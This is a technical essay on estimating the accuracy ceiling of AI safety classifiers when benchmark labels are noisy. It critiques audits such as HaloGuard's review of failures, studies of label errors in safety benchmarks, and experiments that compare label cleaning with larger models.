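Using a judge saves fewer trusted labels if the judge repeats the raters' mistakes. High agreement with trusted labels doesn't guarantee any saving, since a judge can agree with them at any rate below 100% and still have zero correlation with them. Dorner and colleagues found that, on exam questions, yes-or-no verdicts saved more than half of the trusted labels only when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than the task, for instance if the judge has information that the classifier lacks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge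 Evaluations* (2025) adds that the trusted sample has to grow substantially as the judge's accuracy approaches chance.

### Figures to report with a ceiling

A credible estimate of a ceiling should state:

- the measure and the labels it applies to, such as accuracy against a majority vote of three;
- how the developer chose the items, how many there were, and the prevalence of harm among them;
- the number of items with each pattern of votes, by named rater;
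- the size of the trusted subset, how the developer drew it, and who reviewed it;
- the reference labels' rates of missed harm and false alarms in that subset, with intervals;
- how often all the raters were wrong together, beside the number that independence predicts;
- the ceiling with its interval, and how far it moves under other assumptions about dependence;
- the classifier's score, with an interval for its distance from the ceiling.

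## Reviewing the cases where classifier and labels disagree

A random sample with trusted labels is expensive, and reviewers spend most of their time on items nobody disputes. Some developers therefore review only the items on which the classifier contradicts the reference label. For each one, reviewers decide whether the label is wrong, the classifier is wrong, or the policy leaves the case open. In the earlier example of a classifier that scored 93%, its true accuracy depended on how many of its 70 mismatches had wrong labels. Reviewing those 70 would provide that number.

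### Designing the review

Reviewers shouldn't know which verdict came from the classifier and which from the label. Reviewers who helped build the classifier may look for reasons to pass an output if they can see that the classifier passed it. If a batch contains only misses, reviewers can infer that every label was "harmful" even when the verdicts are hidden. Mixing the misses with false alarms and cases where the classifier and label agree, in random order, prevents this.

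At least two people should judge each item independently under the written policy, and the developer should report how often they agreed. Reviewers also need an "undecided" option so that cases the policy doesn't settle aren't counted as classifier or label errors.

Including cases where the classifier and label agree helps hide from reviewers which cases are disagreements. It also lets reviewers find cases where the classifier and label are both wrong in the same way, which they would miss if they looked only at disagreements.

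### The HaloGuard audit

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two open classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that read a user's prompt before the model answers. The developers took 1,420 failures from two rounds of tests on English-language benchmarks and judged each one by their own written policy, which they call a constitution.

| Verdict | Failures | Share |
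|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| Classifier wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Undecided | 41 | 2.9% |

Label errors accounted for 77% of the misses but only 3% of the false alarms. Together with the totals, these percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. Among the misses, annotators had wrongly labeled prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination as harmful. In the few false alarms that were label errors, the classifier had correctly flagged content that annotators had labeled harmless, such as attack instructions framed as fiction.

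The developers then recalculated the error rates. They corrected only the labels they had found to be wrong and still counted undecided and unreviewed failures as errors.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, original labels | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0.909 |
| 0.8B, corrected labels | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| 4B, original labels | 9.6% | 3.5% | 0.921 |
| 4B, corrected labels | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.959 |

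If the verdicts are right, wrong labels explained most of the misses but almost none of the false alarms. Training the classifier to catch the "missed" prompts would mostly have taught it to flag harmless jokes. Cleaner labels would do little to reduce the false alarms, which need a better classifier or a different threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests that annotators were cautious and tended to label borderline prompts harmful.

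Label noise doesn't explain why the larger model misses as many prompts as the smaller one, since the two miss rates are still almost equal after correction. But another table in the same report lists a miss rate of 7.7% and a false alarm rate of 4.7% for the larger model. With those figures, the extra parameters reduced misses and slightly increased false alarms, whereas with the first set they reduced false alarms and left misses unchanged. Both conclusions appear in the report, so it isn't clear whether the miss rate plateaued at all.

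The corrected rates are also hard to reproduce. In one of the two rounds, the review covered 74% of the misses and 63% of the false alarms. If 77% of the reviewed misses were label errors, the correction would remove 57% of all misses and leave a miss rate of about 4.3%, not the reported 3.1%.

The false alarm rate fell by a quarter even though the reviewers confirmed nearly all the false alarms. The developers attribute this to the relabelled misses, which enlarge the pool of safe prompts. To explain the drop, that pool would have to grow by about 30%, which is possible only if harmful prompts outnumber safe ones by at least roughly three to one. But the reported precision and recall imply about two safe prompts for each harmful one. The F1 scores are averages over seven benchmarks, and if the error rates are too, that could explain some of these discrepancies.

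### Were the labels really wrong?

The audit covered prompts, so its percentages may not apply to classifiers of harmful outputs. The asymmetry could even reverse for outputs, because raters without technical knowledge may label an answer as harmless when it contains working instructions.

Judging the disagreements against the constitution also favours the classifier, because the developers used the same constitution to generate its 1.26 million training, evaluation and test examples. Wherever the training worked, the classifier agrees with the constitution. A prompt that is harmful under a benchmark's policy but harmless under the constitution would count as a label error. A developer who plans to enforce the constitution may want that comparison, but it doesn't show that the annotators misapplied their own rules.

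*HaloGuard 1.0* doesn't report how many people reviewed the failures or whether they could see the verdicts. A lenient standard could explain the results, but simple favouritism can't, since the reviewers ruled against the classifier on almost every false alarm. The "safe" answer comes from the classifier in a miss and from the label in a false alarm, and the reviewers sided with "safe" on more than four fifths of the disputed prompts. Someone who called every disputed prompt safe would have found label errors in 100% of the misses and none of the false alarms, which is not very far from the reviewers' 77% and 3%.

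The same figures could therefore come from overcautious annotators or from lenient reviewers. A blind review that also included cases where the classifier and the annotators agreed would help distinguish the two, because lenient reviewers would overturn many of the "harmful" labels in those cases too.

### Errors that a review of failures can't find

Suppose a classifier and its reference labels each make some mistakes on 1,000 outputs, 200 of them truly harmful.

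| Outputs | True label | Reference label | Classifier | In the review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | harmful | harmful | harmful | no |
| 740 | safe | safe | safe | no |
| 30 | safe | harmful | safe | yes |
| 20 | harmful | harmful | safe | yes |
| 30 | safe | safe | harmful | yes |
| 30 | harmful | safe | safe | no |

The classifier and the label disagree on 80 outputs. Reviewers who made no mistakes would find that the label was wrong on 30 of these and the classifier on the other 50. They would not see the 30 harmful outputs in the last row, which the classifier and the label both marked as harmless.

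| | Original labels | After reviewing failures | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| False alarm rate | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% |

The original miss rate was correct because the 30 safe outputs wrongly labeled harmful happened to offset the 30 hidden misses. The review corrects the wrong labels but doesn't find the hidden misses, so the measured miss rate falls by half. In general, a perfect review of every disagreement gives a measured accuracy equal to the true accuracy plus the share of items on which classifier and label are both wrong.

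Even a worthless review would raise the measured accuracy, because it can turn mismatches into matches but never the reverse. If reviewers tossed a coin for each of the 80 mismatches, the measured accuracy would rise from 92% to about 96%.

Reviewing a sample of the cases where classifier and label agree corrects this. In 770 cases, both marked the output as harmless. If reviewers checked a random 300 of these, they would find about 12 harmful outputs, which suggests that roughly 20 to 50 of the 770 are harmful. The estimated miss rate would then be between 21% and 32%, which is a wide range but excludes the misleading 12%.

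Medical researchers know this problem from discrepant resolution, in which they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and apply a third test only where the two disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems this causes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, advises against the practice because it produces biased estimates.

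Some researchers retest the mismatches but don't change the scores. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new test on 55 of 86 mismatches. The researchers still did not reclassify any results, because they had retested only the mismatches and the third test could also be wrong.

The HaloGuard developers call their corrected figures conservative because they counted unreviewed failures as errors. But any harmful prompts that both the classifier and the annotators judged safe would push the miss rate back up. If there were two safe prompts for each harmful one, and 1% of the prompts that both judged safe were actually harmful, the smaller model's corrected miss rate would rise from 3.1% to about 5%. If about 3.5% were harmful, it would return to 9.5%.

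A rate of 3.5% is unlikely by the developers' own standard, because they found harm in only 3% of the prompts that the classifier flagged and the annotators passed, and prompts that neither flagged should contain less. The true miss rate under the constitution is therefore probably higher than the corrected figure but well below the original one.

### Label errors in general benchmarks

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a program to search ten popular test sets for labels that conflicted with a model's confident predictions, then had people check the flagged labels. It estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. This is a minimum because it excludes errors the program didn't flag. Correcting or removing the wrong labels did not change the models' rankings on the benchmarks.

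Specialised benchmarks can have much higher rates of label error. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used five copies of an AI auditor to check 1,047 test items from MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. For 279 items (26.6%), at least four of the five copies flagged the label as suspicious. Physicians reviewed seven cases at that stage and agreed that all seven contained an error. Seven cases are too few to confirm the rate, because all seven could plausibly be errors even if only about two thirds of the flags were right.

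Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Normally, stronger models match the answer key more often. When the key is wrong, they may match it less often. Land and Bikel described each question with an extended version of the earlier item response formula:

$$P(\text{match}) = c + \frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

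As before, θ is ability and b is difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The chance of a match moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the model to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the second version fitted better. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, compared with 81.5% for the GLAD model described earlier.

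The method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the rest. But there were about 18,000 questions in the rest, so 3% of them is around 550, compared with about 710 among the flagged ones. A team that reviewed only the flagged questions would miss roughly two fifths of the bad labels. The verdicts came mainly from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong models, so if those models made the same error as the answer key, the label would be counted as correct.

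Land and Bikel also found a reward model (a model that scores answers for use in training) that matched the wrong labels 78% of the time on benchmarks of which answer people prefer, compared with 38% for similar models. Reviewing only this model's disagreements with the labels would therefore miss most of the label errors. The model may have been trained on the benchmarks' data or tuned too closely to them.

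### Label errors in safety benchmarks

The *CourtGuard* developers reviewed items that their system had flagged but the benchmark had labeled safe. They changed a label only if all three reviewers accepted the system's reasoning, so the reviewers were not blind. They changed 14.4% of the labels in a sample from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations, and 14.7% in one from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers.

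The best version's accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 72% to 86%, an increase about equal to the share of labels changed. A rise of that size was expected, because the developers had picked the items from those where their own system disagreed with the labels. The accuracy of WildGuard, a competing classifier, also rose, from 66% to 77%, which is some evidence that the corrections didn't favor only the developers' system.

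ToxicChat is also one of the seven HaloGuard benchmarks. The CourtGuard developers found dozens of ToxicChat labels that were too lenient, while the HaloGuard developers found only about 15 such labels among all their false alarms, but hundreds that were too strict. Both findings could be right, since one team judged responses as well as prompts and the teams used different policies. But the CourtGuard developers looked only at cases their system had flagged, so they could not have found labels that were too strict.

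Reviewing every item avoids this kind of selection. *ATBench* (2026) is a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents' actions. Five of its authors checked every record before release and changed the safe-or-unsafe label on only five records, four of them from unsafe to safe. They also made 165 corrections to more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, on 129 records. The reviewers had built the benchmark themselves, so this isn't an independent audit either.

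Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent check in *Just Ask Jev*. They tested Jev, a commercial detector from TypeSafe AI, on 44 benchmarks of harmful or otherwise unwanted model behaviour. Cases where Jev confidently disagreed with the labels exposed defects in three benchmarks. In one, a label meant to record whether a model deferred to the user's opinion actually recorded whether the model's answer was correct. After the researchers set such defects aside, Jev was wrong in a quarter of the remaining disagreements.

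Their data also allow a check on how many errors a review of mismatches can miss. Five people labelled each of 1,360 responses to harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of attacks on safety training, including those on which Jev and the benchmark's automatic scorer agreed. Jev and the scorer disagreed on 116 responses, and the people agreed with Jev on 49% of them. Reviewing only those 116 would have found 59 errors by Jev and put its accuracy at 95.7%.

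Jev's kappa against the human labels on all the responses was 0.81. If between a quarter and three quarters of the responses were harmful, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 90–93%. Jev and the scorer must then have shared roughly 40 to 70 errors, and a review of their disagreements would have missed all of them.

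## Experiments that change the labels or the model

Developers can also look for the cause of a plateau by trying cleaner labels and a larger model separately, measuring the score after each change. If only one change raises the score much, it probably addressed the cause. The results can be hard to interpret because errors in the training labels and errors in the test labels have different effects.

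### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

Random errors in training labels tend to cancel out, and more data strengthens the effect. If raters flip 30% of labels at random, the majority label among 11 nearly identical outputs is wrong about 8% of the time. Among 101 such outputs, it is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

Noise still has a cost. If raters flip a share η of labels, the difference between the labels of harmful and safe outputs shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. For borderline outputs, matching the precision of n clean labels then takes about

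$$n_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{n}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

noisy ones. That is 1.6 times as many labels at 10% noise and 6.3 times as many at 30%. At 50%, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the errors are random, and extra data won't correct mistakes that raters make consistently.

If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores about 90%, and adding more outputs to the test set doesn't change that.

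| Change | Wrong test labels are the limit | Random training errors are the limit | The model is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the test labels | score rises | little change | little change |
| Correct the training labels | little change | score rises | little change |
| Add similar training data | little change | score rises | little change |
| Train a larger model | little change | unclear | score rises |

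Results from real projects usually have more than one explanation. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), removing suspect training labels never improved a classifier that predicts which apps Google will remove. Under 1% of the 870,514 apps had labels that all three detection methods flagged as suspect, so removing those labels could hardly have changed the score. The test labels were collected the same way and had the same kinds of error, so a classifier that stopped making those errors would have lost points wherever the test labels were wrong.

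Image classifiers can tolerate far more errors in their training labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) found no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, when half the training labels were wrong. But ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so random errors are spread across many wrong labels and the right label remains the most common. If the only labels were "safe" and "harmful" and half were wrong at random, a classifier could learn nothing from them.

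### A test on 563,000 harmful and harmless outputs

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of label noise from those of model capacity in harmful-output classifiers. They sent 9,968 prompts, many of them turned into attacks, to 16 language models and collected 563,216 responses. Seven model judges labelled the responses, and the majority vote became the training label. Fleiss' kappa among the judges was only 0.23.

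Much of this disagreement was systematic. Two of the judges ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and their kappa with each other was 0.03. The majority vote therefore combined several definitions of harm, and more data would not average out the differences.

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues kept only responses that either no judge or at least five judges had flagged. About 307,000 responses remained, and kappa rose to 0.81. This rise was inevitable because the rule discards the responses on which the judges disagreed most.

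Jeon and colleagues then trained classifiers of two sizes, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the full set and on the filtered one. Both were encoders, models that read a whole text at once and output a label without generating text. They stated in advance that if the filtered labels raised both precision and recall on new data, they would conclude that the bottleneck was label noise and not model capacity.

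The test set held 42,899 responses from four newer models to prompts from two other benchmarks. The smaller classifier had an F1 of 0.55 on the full set and 0.80 on the subset where the judges largely agreed. Jeon and colleagues concluded that annotation noise was a primary limit, more than the type of model.

The rise from 0.55 to 0.80 comes from changing the test items, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Agreed-on items are easier even when every label is right. For example, one judge based on Claude had an F1 of 0.32 on the full test set, where it flagged a quarter of all responses. Its F1 was 0.999 on the subset because the selection had removed its false alarms. Jeon and colleagues note that the judges' precision on the subset is perfect by construction.

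A fairer comparison keeps the test items fixed and changes only the training labels or the model. An appendix to the paper has the figures for the subset of items that raters agreed on.

| Classifier | Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | all | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.800 | 0.930 |
| 150M | filtered | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.853 | 0.883 |
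| 400M | all | 0.984 | 0.750 | 0.851 | 0.960 |
| 400M | filtered | 0.904 | 0.896 | 0.900 | 0.922 |

Filtering the training labels raised F1 by about 0.05 for both classifiers, a fifth of the rise from changing the test items. Switching to the larger classifier also raised F1 by about 0.05.

The results in the other columns are better for the larger classifier than for filtering. Filtering raised recall but lowered precision, so it didn't meet the rule that Jeon and colleagues had set. It also lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, while the larger classifier raised it. Like the average precision used earlier for hate speech, this measure doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for flagging. The filtered labels seem mainly to have made the classifiers flag more, which a lower threshold could also have done. Filtering removed nearly half the training data, including the hard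 cases, which may be why the classifiers ranked responses less well afterwards.

On the full test set, the larger classifier missed 15% of harmful responses, compared with 42% for the smaller one, but most of this drop could come from flagging more responses overall. The larger classifier flagged 13.4% of responses, and the smaller one 4.8%. The larger one caught about 600 to 700 more harmful responses but wrongly flagged about 3,000 more safe ones, and its F1 was lower, at 0.45. Its AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful response above a random safe one, was also lower, at 0.929 compared with 0.939. The comparison on the subset is better evidence that capacity had been the limit, because there the larger classifier also ranked responses better.

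Some of the misses occur because the classifiers read only the last question and answer, while some attacks spread a harmful request over several turns. Better labels can't supply the missing context.

### Where the test labels came from

The full-set scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the test labels in two ways. One passage describes them as inherited from the benchmarks' prompts, with no separate labelling of the responses. Another describes them as human-adjudicated annotations suitable for measuring accuracy.

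The published error rates suggest that the labels were assigned to the responses rather than inherited. The share of harmful items equals the share flagged, times precision, divided by recall. For the larger classifier this is 13.4% × 0.304 / 0.854, or 4.8%, and the figures for the Claude-based judge give the same result. Inherited labels should mark most of the test set as harmful, because most of the prompts in the two benchmarks were written to provoke harmful answers. A share of about 5% fits labels on the responses much better, since new models refuse most such requests.

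Jeon and colleagues generated those responses for their study, so the benchmarks' creators can't have labelled them. If model judges supplied the labels, an F1 of 0.55 measures agreement with those judges, and a classifier that applied a written policy perfectly might not score much higher. Jeon and colleagues plan to test on human-curated data next, which would help to settle this.

### Other attempts to clean training labels

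Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern in prompt classifiers. They removed training examples that a model kept getting wrong, then retrained the classifier.

| Test set | F1, before and after | Area under precision-recall curve, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.632 → 0.648 | 0.702 → 0.694 |
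| ToxicChat | 0.492 → 0.589 | 0.442 → 0.434 |
| HarmBench | 0.846 → 0.988 | 1 → 1 |
| WildGuard | 0.829 → 0.867 | 0.899 → 0.931 |

F1 rose on all four sets, but the classifier ranked prompts clearly better only on WildGuard. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so precision there is always perfect and F1 depends on recall alone. The F1 scores there imply that recall rose from 73% to 98%. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 1, so this gain could again come from flagging more prompts.

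Cleaning training labels may not help much when most of them are already right. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) trained simulated raters whose labels matched the clean ones 95% of the time. Fine-tuning a toxicity classifier on clean labels then improved its AUROC by 0.6% over the simplest baseline. When the simulated raters matched the clean labels 95.5% of the time, the gain fell to 0.1%.

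### Adding noise on purpose

Adding errors to training labels shows how sensitive a classifier is to such errors, even if nobody knows which of the original labels are wrong. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, did this with 127,465 labelled conversations and measured performance as the average F1 on three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

| Training labels flipped at random | LeanGuard, 395M parameters | T5, 220M parameters |
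|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

Flipping 30% of the training labels lowered LeanGuard's score by 2.5 points, less than the gap between the two models on clean labels. Flipping 30% of the test labels would lower the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate classifier by 24 points, to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

If the line extends backwards, removing random errors from a tenth of the original training labels would raise LeanGuard's score by about a point, so random label noise probably doesn't explain most of its remaining errors. Real labelling errors do more harm than random flips, however, because they can be one-sided, and a classifier can learn that bias. In *Protect* (2025), a stronger model relabelled a safety dataset and changed about 21% of the labels, mostly on items that the original labels had wrongly marked as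 failing.

### Learning curves

Na's classifier scored 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the same conversations, so four times as much data added only about 1.5 points. The 30% noise experiment fits this learning curve, which shows the score for growing amounts of training data, reasonably well. By the formula above, the full set with 30% of its labels flipped is about as useful as a sixth of the clean set, and the classifier trained on it scored slightly below the one trained on the clean quarter.

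Other safety classifiers have gained more from extra data. In *Libra* (2025), a project on Chinese-language safety, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% as the developers increased synthetic training data exponentially. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found a sharp improvement at 2.4 billion training tokens (pieces of text) but almost none between 4.8 and 9.6 billion.

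If accuracy is still rising as training data is added, the classifier hasn't reached the ceiling set by the test labels. A plateau is much less informative, because it could mean that the test labels are noisy, the model is too small to use the extra data, or the new data repeats what was in the old data.

### Larger models trained on the same data

Comparing model sizes is useful only if the training data stay the same. *GLiGuard* (2026), a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, outperforms the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, but the two differ in design and training data as well as size. Ilin and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters scored below one with 0.3 billion on both of their test sets. The larger model's F1 on ToxicChat was only 0.21, so noisy test labels can't explain its low score.

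In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained small and large versions of one base model on the same 1.9 million examples. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised F1 from 83.8 to 87.1 on prompts and from 66.8 to 74.1 on responses. The small model's size clearly limited its accuracy, especially on responses. *GuardReasoner* (2025) and *ExpGuard* (2026) also report better results with larger models.

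The gains shrink as the models grow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, tested many classifiers on the same responses from five benchmarks.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 0.6, 4, 8 | 79.2, 81.1, 81.3 |
| GuardReasoner | 1, 3, 8 | 79.0, 80.4, 81.0 |
| REALGUARD | 1, 3, 8 | 79.8, 81.4, 81.6 |

No classifier in the comparison scored above 81.7, but this may not be a ceiling. The REALGUARD models started from the GuardReasoner models and trained on the same corpus, so the two families could share weaknesses that a larger model wouldn't remove.

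On BeaverTails, one of the five benchmarks, the best classifier that Liu and colleagues tested scored 87.6, and most of the others scored between 84 and 87. But *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) lists a score of 89.9 for BeaverDam, an older classifier from the BeaverTails project. If both comparisons used the same test items, a classifier can score at least 89.9 against these labels. BeaverDam was trained on the project's labels, so part of its lead may come from reproducing the annotators' habits.

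### Plateaus that later classifiers passed

If a later classifier scores well above a plateau on the same test labels, those labels can't have caused the plateau. The F1 scores for prompt classifiers in the table come from *HaloGuard 1.0*.

| Classifier | Size | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 8B | 81.6 | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 88.9 | 70.8 | 85.8 |
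| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 88.9 | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard | 7B | 88.1 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| HaloGuard | 0.8B | 95.9 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| HaloGuard | 4B | 96.2 | 84.5 | 92.1 |

Three classifiers from different developers scored between 88 and 89 on WildGuardTest, and several more in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored between 87 and 90. HaloGuard scored 96 with fewer parameters. If that score is sound, the labels allowed scores at least seven points higher than those of the first three classifiers, although a developer who saw only the lower scores might well have blamed the labels.

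HaloGuard's lead may come partly from its training data, which include 49,550 records from WildGuard, the project that produced the test. Similar training data can't fully explain the lead, because PolyGuard and GuardReasoner were also trained on WildGuard's training set and scored below 90. The HaloGuard developers describe safeguards against test items entering the training data, but their list of sources marks only the Aegis and ToxicChat records, not the WildGuard records, as coming from training sets.

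A second benchmark casts more doubt on HaloGuard's score of 96. Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuardPrompts by translating WildGuard's test set into 16 other languages and keeping the English originals. If the English prompts and labels are the same, HaloGuard should score about 96 on them again. Its smaller version scored 87.1 and its larger version 90.3. The smaller version wrongly flagged 22% of the safe English prompts, which is too many for an F1 near 96 on a set with a similar share of harmful prompts.

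Kumar and colleagues used other models to review the labels, which may have changed some of them, and the HaloGuard developers may have used a different threshold. Across all 17 languages, the larger HaloGuard scored 88.0 and the best PolyGuard model scored 87.1, so on this test the plateau near 89 has barely changed.

Much of the apparent progress on ToxicChat comes from a single setting. The HaloGuard table appears to use Qwen3Guard's strict setting, which counts "controversial" prompts as harmful. When Liu and colleagues counted them as safe, the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 68.5 to 82.7, close to HaloGuard's 84.5, with no corrected labels or new training. The same change lowered its score on the Aegis test from 91.6 to 76.2, because the two benchmarks define harmful content differently. A developer should therefore try other thresholds, chosen on separate data, before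 attributing a plateau to the labels or the model.

A classifier that passes a plateau also isn't necessarily more accurate by the written policy, since it may only have learned more of its raters' mistakes.

### Relabelling the test set with more raters

A developer can measure the effect of noisy test labels directly by collecting more labels for a random sample of the test set and scoring the same classifiers again. The table shows the expected results if each rater is right 90% of the time and all errors are independent.

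| Labels used for scoring | Classifier with 90% accuracy | Classifier with 95% accuracy | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 82.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Majority of three | 87.8% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Majority of five | 89.3% | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Using five raters instead of one raises both imperfect classifiers' scores by seven or eight points, which had been lost to label noise. Almost all the remaining errors come from the classifiers. The gap between the two classifiers also grows from 4 points to nearly 5, so a real improvement is easier to detect.

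The sample chosen for relabelling has to be random. For *GuardReasoner*, three annotators relabelled only cases the model got wrong, and the scores rose. Like the audits described earlier, that procedure can only raise a score or leave it unchanged.

More raters also help to identify outputs on which people are truly divided, though this takes larger panels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that using more than about 20 raters per item did little to make measurements of polarisation more reliable. A safety team could start with five raters on every sampled output and add more where the votes are split. It would also need to add raters to some of the unanimous outputs, because a small panel can agree by chance.
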